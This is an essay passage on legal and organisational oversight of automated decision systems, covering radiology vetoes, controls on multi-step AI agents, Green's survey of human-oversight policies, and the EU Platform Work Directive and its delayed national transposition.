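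Medical imaging is the best candidate for a strict veto. Radiologists have time to read each scan, they contribute their own reading, and a missed diagnosis can kill. The hospital should have specialists examine disagreements between the radiologist and the AI, along with a sample of cases where the two agree, because both may have made the same mistake. If the specialists find a pattern, the hospital can suspend the tool for the conditions or patient groups affected and report the problem to the vendor, as Gaube and colleagues suggest in their radiology example. The veto should be reviewed as the tools improve.

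### AI agents that act in many steps

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as searching records, sending messages or changing files. Both kinds of human veto are harder to apply to an agent, because its output is a series of actions rather than one recommendation that someone can accept or reject.

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its system with an agent that takes 60 steps per claim, or 240,000 steps a day. If a person spent ten seconds approving each step, the agency would need about 95 people for approvals alone, and ten seconds would rarely be enough to judge a step. Even if each step is right 99.9% of the time, about 6% of claims will contain a faulty step unless the mistakes are corrected.

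A reviewer may also see the problem too late. Gaube and colleagues point out that the first sign of trouble can appear far from the point of failure, and that this delay limits the time to intervene. At step 7 the agent might open the file of another claimant with the same name. Every later step could look sensible, and a person who approves the refusal at step 58 would see a coherent explanation based on the wrong person's income. When several agents interact, the sign may be visible only in their combined behaviour.

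A law can't realistically require someone to follow all this as it happens. But it can require the organisation to control what the agent is able to do:

1. The organisation gives the agent access only to the records and tools it needs. An agent without permission to delete files doesn't need a supervisor who watches for deletions.
2. It lists the actions that are hard to undo, and the software blocks these until a person approves them.
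3. It keeps a log that the agent cannot alter.
4. It sets limits that stop the agent automatically, such as a maximum number of payments an hour, and names someone who can cut off its access at any time.
5. It checks a sample of finished tasks against the original documents.

The second duty is manageable if the list is short. If the agent refuses a fifth of claims and only refusals need approval, handlers would receive 800 a day. Each of 50 handlers would then review 16, with about 26 minutes for each. They should see the original documents as well as the agent's summary, or they won't notice when it has opened the wrong file.

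The list is hard to draw up because even a routine action, such as sending an email, can be irreversible, and a hundred small database changes that are each reversible can together make the original impossible to reconstruct. The provider knows which actions the software can perform and the deployer knows what they would lead to, so the law should require both to contribute to the list. The organisation should also rehearse cutting off the agent's access, since stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave records in a worse state than before.

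### What Green found in 41 policies

Many legislators have settled for much less than this. Green sorted the 41 policies in the survey by what they mainly ask of human oversight:

| Approach | Number of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions based "solely" on automation | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies |
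| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington state's law on facial recognition |

Green considers the first approach the least demanding and the third the most. Only 23 of the 41 documents are laws or bills, and 20 of those take the first approach. Ten of the 14 documents that emphasise discretion concern American risk assessment tools for criminal justice or child welfare, and several come from the organisations that developed or used them. Green found the documents by searching, so the survey can't show how common each approach is worldwide. It also predates the final AI Act.

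Green objects that there is only weak evidence that human oversight policies work, and that they make flawed systems look acceptable. The clearest example of the second problem is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it needs to be good enough for that purpose, since a judge's discretion doesn't improve it.

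The same reasoning lets an agency claim credit for a system and avoid blame for it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When people criticised the algorithm, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

### Make the agency prove its case

Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, puts the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts an algorithm for important decisions. The agency first has to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses cross a "red line", and Green puts police facial recognition among them, since better accuracy would only make the surveillance more effective. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far tests have shown the algorithm to be accurate and fair:

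| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

At the benefits agency, a well-tested system could compare income with a limit, because that needs little discretion. Deciding whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job needs much more, so handlers should keep that decision even if the system is good at the arithmetic.

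If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find obvious problems, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the system, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group. None of the surveyed policies required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

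Finally, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green bases this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a procedure like the one for new regulations, in which the agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments.

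This is a better starting point than assuming a reviewer will catch the errors. It also puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. But it faces three serious objections.

One problem with requiring approval before use is delay. If the AI gets 2% of claims wrong and unaided handlers get 4% wrong, each month of waiting results in about 1,700 more wrong decisions. Requiring the whole procedure again after every software update would also discourage useful corrections. But nobody knows whether the AI is better until it has been tested. A law could set a deadline for the public body's decision, allow a small pilot in the meantime, and require new approval only for substantial changes. It could also allow urgent corrections to be made immediately and reported afterwards.

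Evidence is also scarce, although a large agency can produce its own. Handlers could review 20,000 old claims with known correct answers, including 400 that the system got wrong. At six minutes a claim and €50 an hour, this would cost €100,000, or 2% of the cost of having handlers approve every decision for a year. Using 400 wrong and 1,000 correct decisions would cut the cost to €7,000, but handlers would become unusually alert if more than a quarter of the claims contained errors. Small towns could share one test if they use the same system in similar conditions. Such tests are impossible where there is no agreed correct answer, and in those cases Green's burden of proof would often rule out the algorithm. That seems right for prison sentences but too strict for a tool that suggests which library books to buy. Green would apply the procedure only above some threshold of importance, which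 a legislature would have to define.

The objection about private firms is the hardest to answer. Green's criticism of human oversight applies to companies too, but the proposal for public approval is designed for governments, and a bank has no publicly elected body to give that approval. Legislators could instead require companies to test their oversight in advance and keep the results for inspectors, and require a regulator's approval only for the most dangerous uses. There would be no public debate, but where a system manages workers, their representatives could take part, an approach the EU has partly adopted.

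Even in government, public approval can fail to protect a minority. Most voters don't claim unemployment benefit, and they might approve a system that saves them money by wrongly refusing people who do. The law therefore needs minimum standards that a majority can't waive.

### Three kinds of rule in one directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing companies. It prohibits some practices, requires humans to make certain decisions and imposes organisational requirements. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees.

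Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated systems to do any of the following:

- process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, or on their private conversations
- collect data on them when they are neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether they will exercise fundamental rights, for instance by joining a union
- infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, health or sexual orientation
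- identify them by comparing their biometric data with a database of many people

A platform may still check a courier's face against that courier's own earlier photograph, if data protection law allows it. The ban on emotional data also covers software that looks for anger in the wording of a driver's messages, which the AI Act's ban does not cover as the Commission reads it. A platform can't avoid these rules by asking for consent, because workers often can't refuse without risking their contract, according to the directive's recitals.

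Article 10(5) requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. This fits the five tests well. A platform dismisses far fewer people than it assigns deliveries, couriers who lose their accounts lose income at once, and they may know that a restaurant caused the delays. The rule's weakness is that the directive doesn't define what it means for a person to "take" a decision, or how long they must spend on it. But workers are entitled to written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and to discuss it with a competent contact person, so a manager who approves suspensions without reviewing them may have trouble explaining them.

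The rule may also cover more decisions than platforms expect. According to the recitals, restricting an account includes limiting access to assignments. If an algorithm would offer a courier fewer orders because of a low rating, a person might have to make that decision instead. The article also has no exception for emergencies, so if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform needs someone on duty to suspend the driver.

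For oversight in general, platforms must provide "sufficient human resources" and give overseers the competence, training and authority to override decisions. They must also protect overseers from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing this job. This protection is one of the more practical defences against overseers becoming a moral crumple zone, but Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires support for overseers, doesn't spell it out. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, they must take the necessary steps, which may include changing or abandoning the system.

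An organisation can perform most of these duties, though courts will have to decide much of what "sufficient" means. One deadline looks badly drafted. A platform must answer a worker's request for review within two weeks of the request, but it must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks of adopting the decision. Read literally, this means that if a courier requests a review 10 days after the decision, the platform may answer as late as day 24, ten days after the correction was due. National laws could fix this by giving workers a clear date for both the answer and the correction.

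Data protection authorities enforce these rules where they concern personal data, with fines up to the GDPR's higher limit.

### Most countries missed the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

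A directive generally binds private companies only through national law. If an algorithm closes a courier's account, the courier can't yet sue the platform under Article 10(5) in most of the EU, though the GDPR and existing labour law may help.

*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take governments to court, which can impose fines. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay with the whistleblower directive. But some governments may be waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the rules, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them.

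National laws may also vary in strength. Before Estonia adopted its law, its economy minister, Erkki Keldo, said the country would do the minimum the directive requires. He still expected platforms to have to justify blocking an account, according to ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*. Kaire Holts, who studies platform work at Tallinn University of Technology, saw strong lobbying by one Estonian platform in that debate and little sign of workers' representatives. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protection in other kinds of work, Europinione reports. By its own terms, the directive is not a valid ground for reducing the protection platform workers already have.

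### When nobody can oversee the system effectively

For some systems, no realistic staffing or design will let people catch enough errors in time. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do it. In such cases, the legislature can ban the use, require the system to be slower or smaller, or openly accept the risk.

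A ban makes most sense when errors do severe, irreversible harm and people can manage without the system. Consider a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime if released before trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right, so nobody can fully measure the tool's errors. A defendant jailed because of a wrong prediction can't get that time back. A ban wouldn't stop judges from making this kind of mistake themselves, but their mistakes vary, while a faulty tool can repeat the same one in thousands of cases.

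Slowing the system down works when waiting does less harm than an unchecked error. In the earlier example, a faulty update made the benefits system refuse 48 more part-time workers a day, which an analyst could spot on the first day. If the agency held all refusals for two days, the analyst could stop the faulty ones before any claimant received a letter, and no handler would have to read all 4,000 decisions. However, people rightly refused would learn of it two days later, and those wrongly refused would wait longer to appeal if nobody noticed the error. An agency could also limit a new system to 100 claims a day until it has measured the errors, so that a serious fault affects few people.

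Neither response helps when delay is dangerous. An automated insulin pump adjusts the dose while the patient sleeps, so nobody can approve each change, and a slower pump might react too late. A ban would send patients back to methods that may be less safe. It is reasonable to accept some risk here, with alarms, a maximum dose that the software can't exceed, and monitoring across many patients to find faults that no single patient would notice.

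Patients can usually decide for themselves whether a pump is worth the risk, but benefit claimants can't take their claim to another agency, so the state should need a stronger justification before accepting a risk for them. The law could require the head of the agency to publish an estimate of how many people the system will harm, explain why the alternatives are worse, and renew the decision every year. The agency should compensate people for wrong decisions without making them prove fault. It should not appoint a reviewer who has no real chance of preventing the errors.
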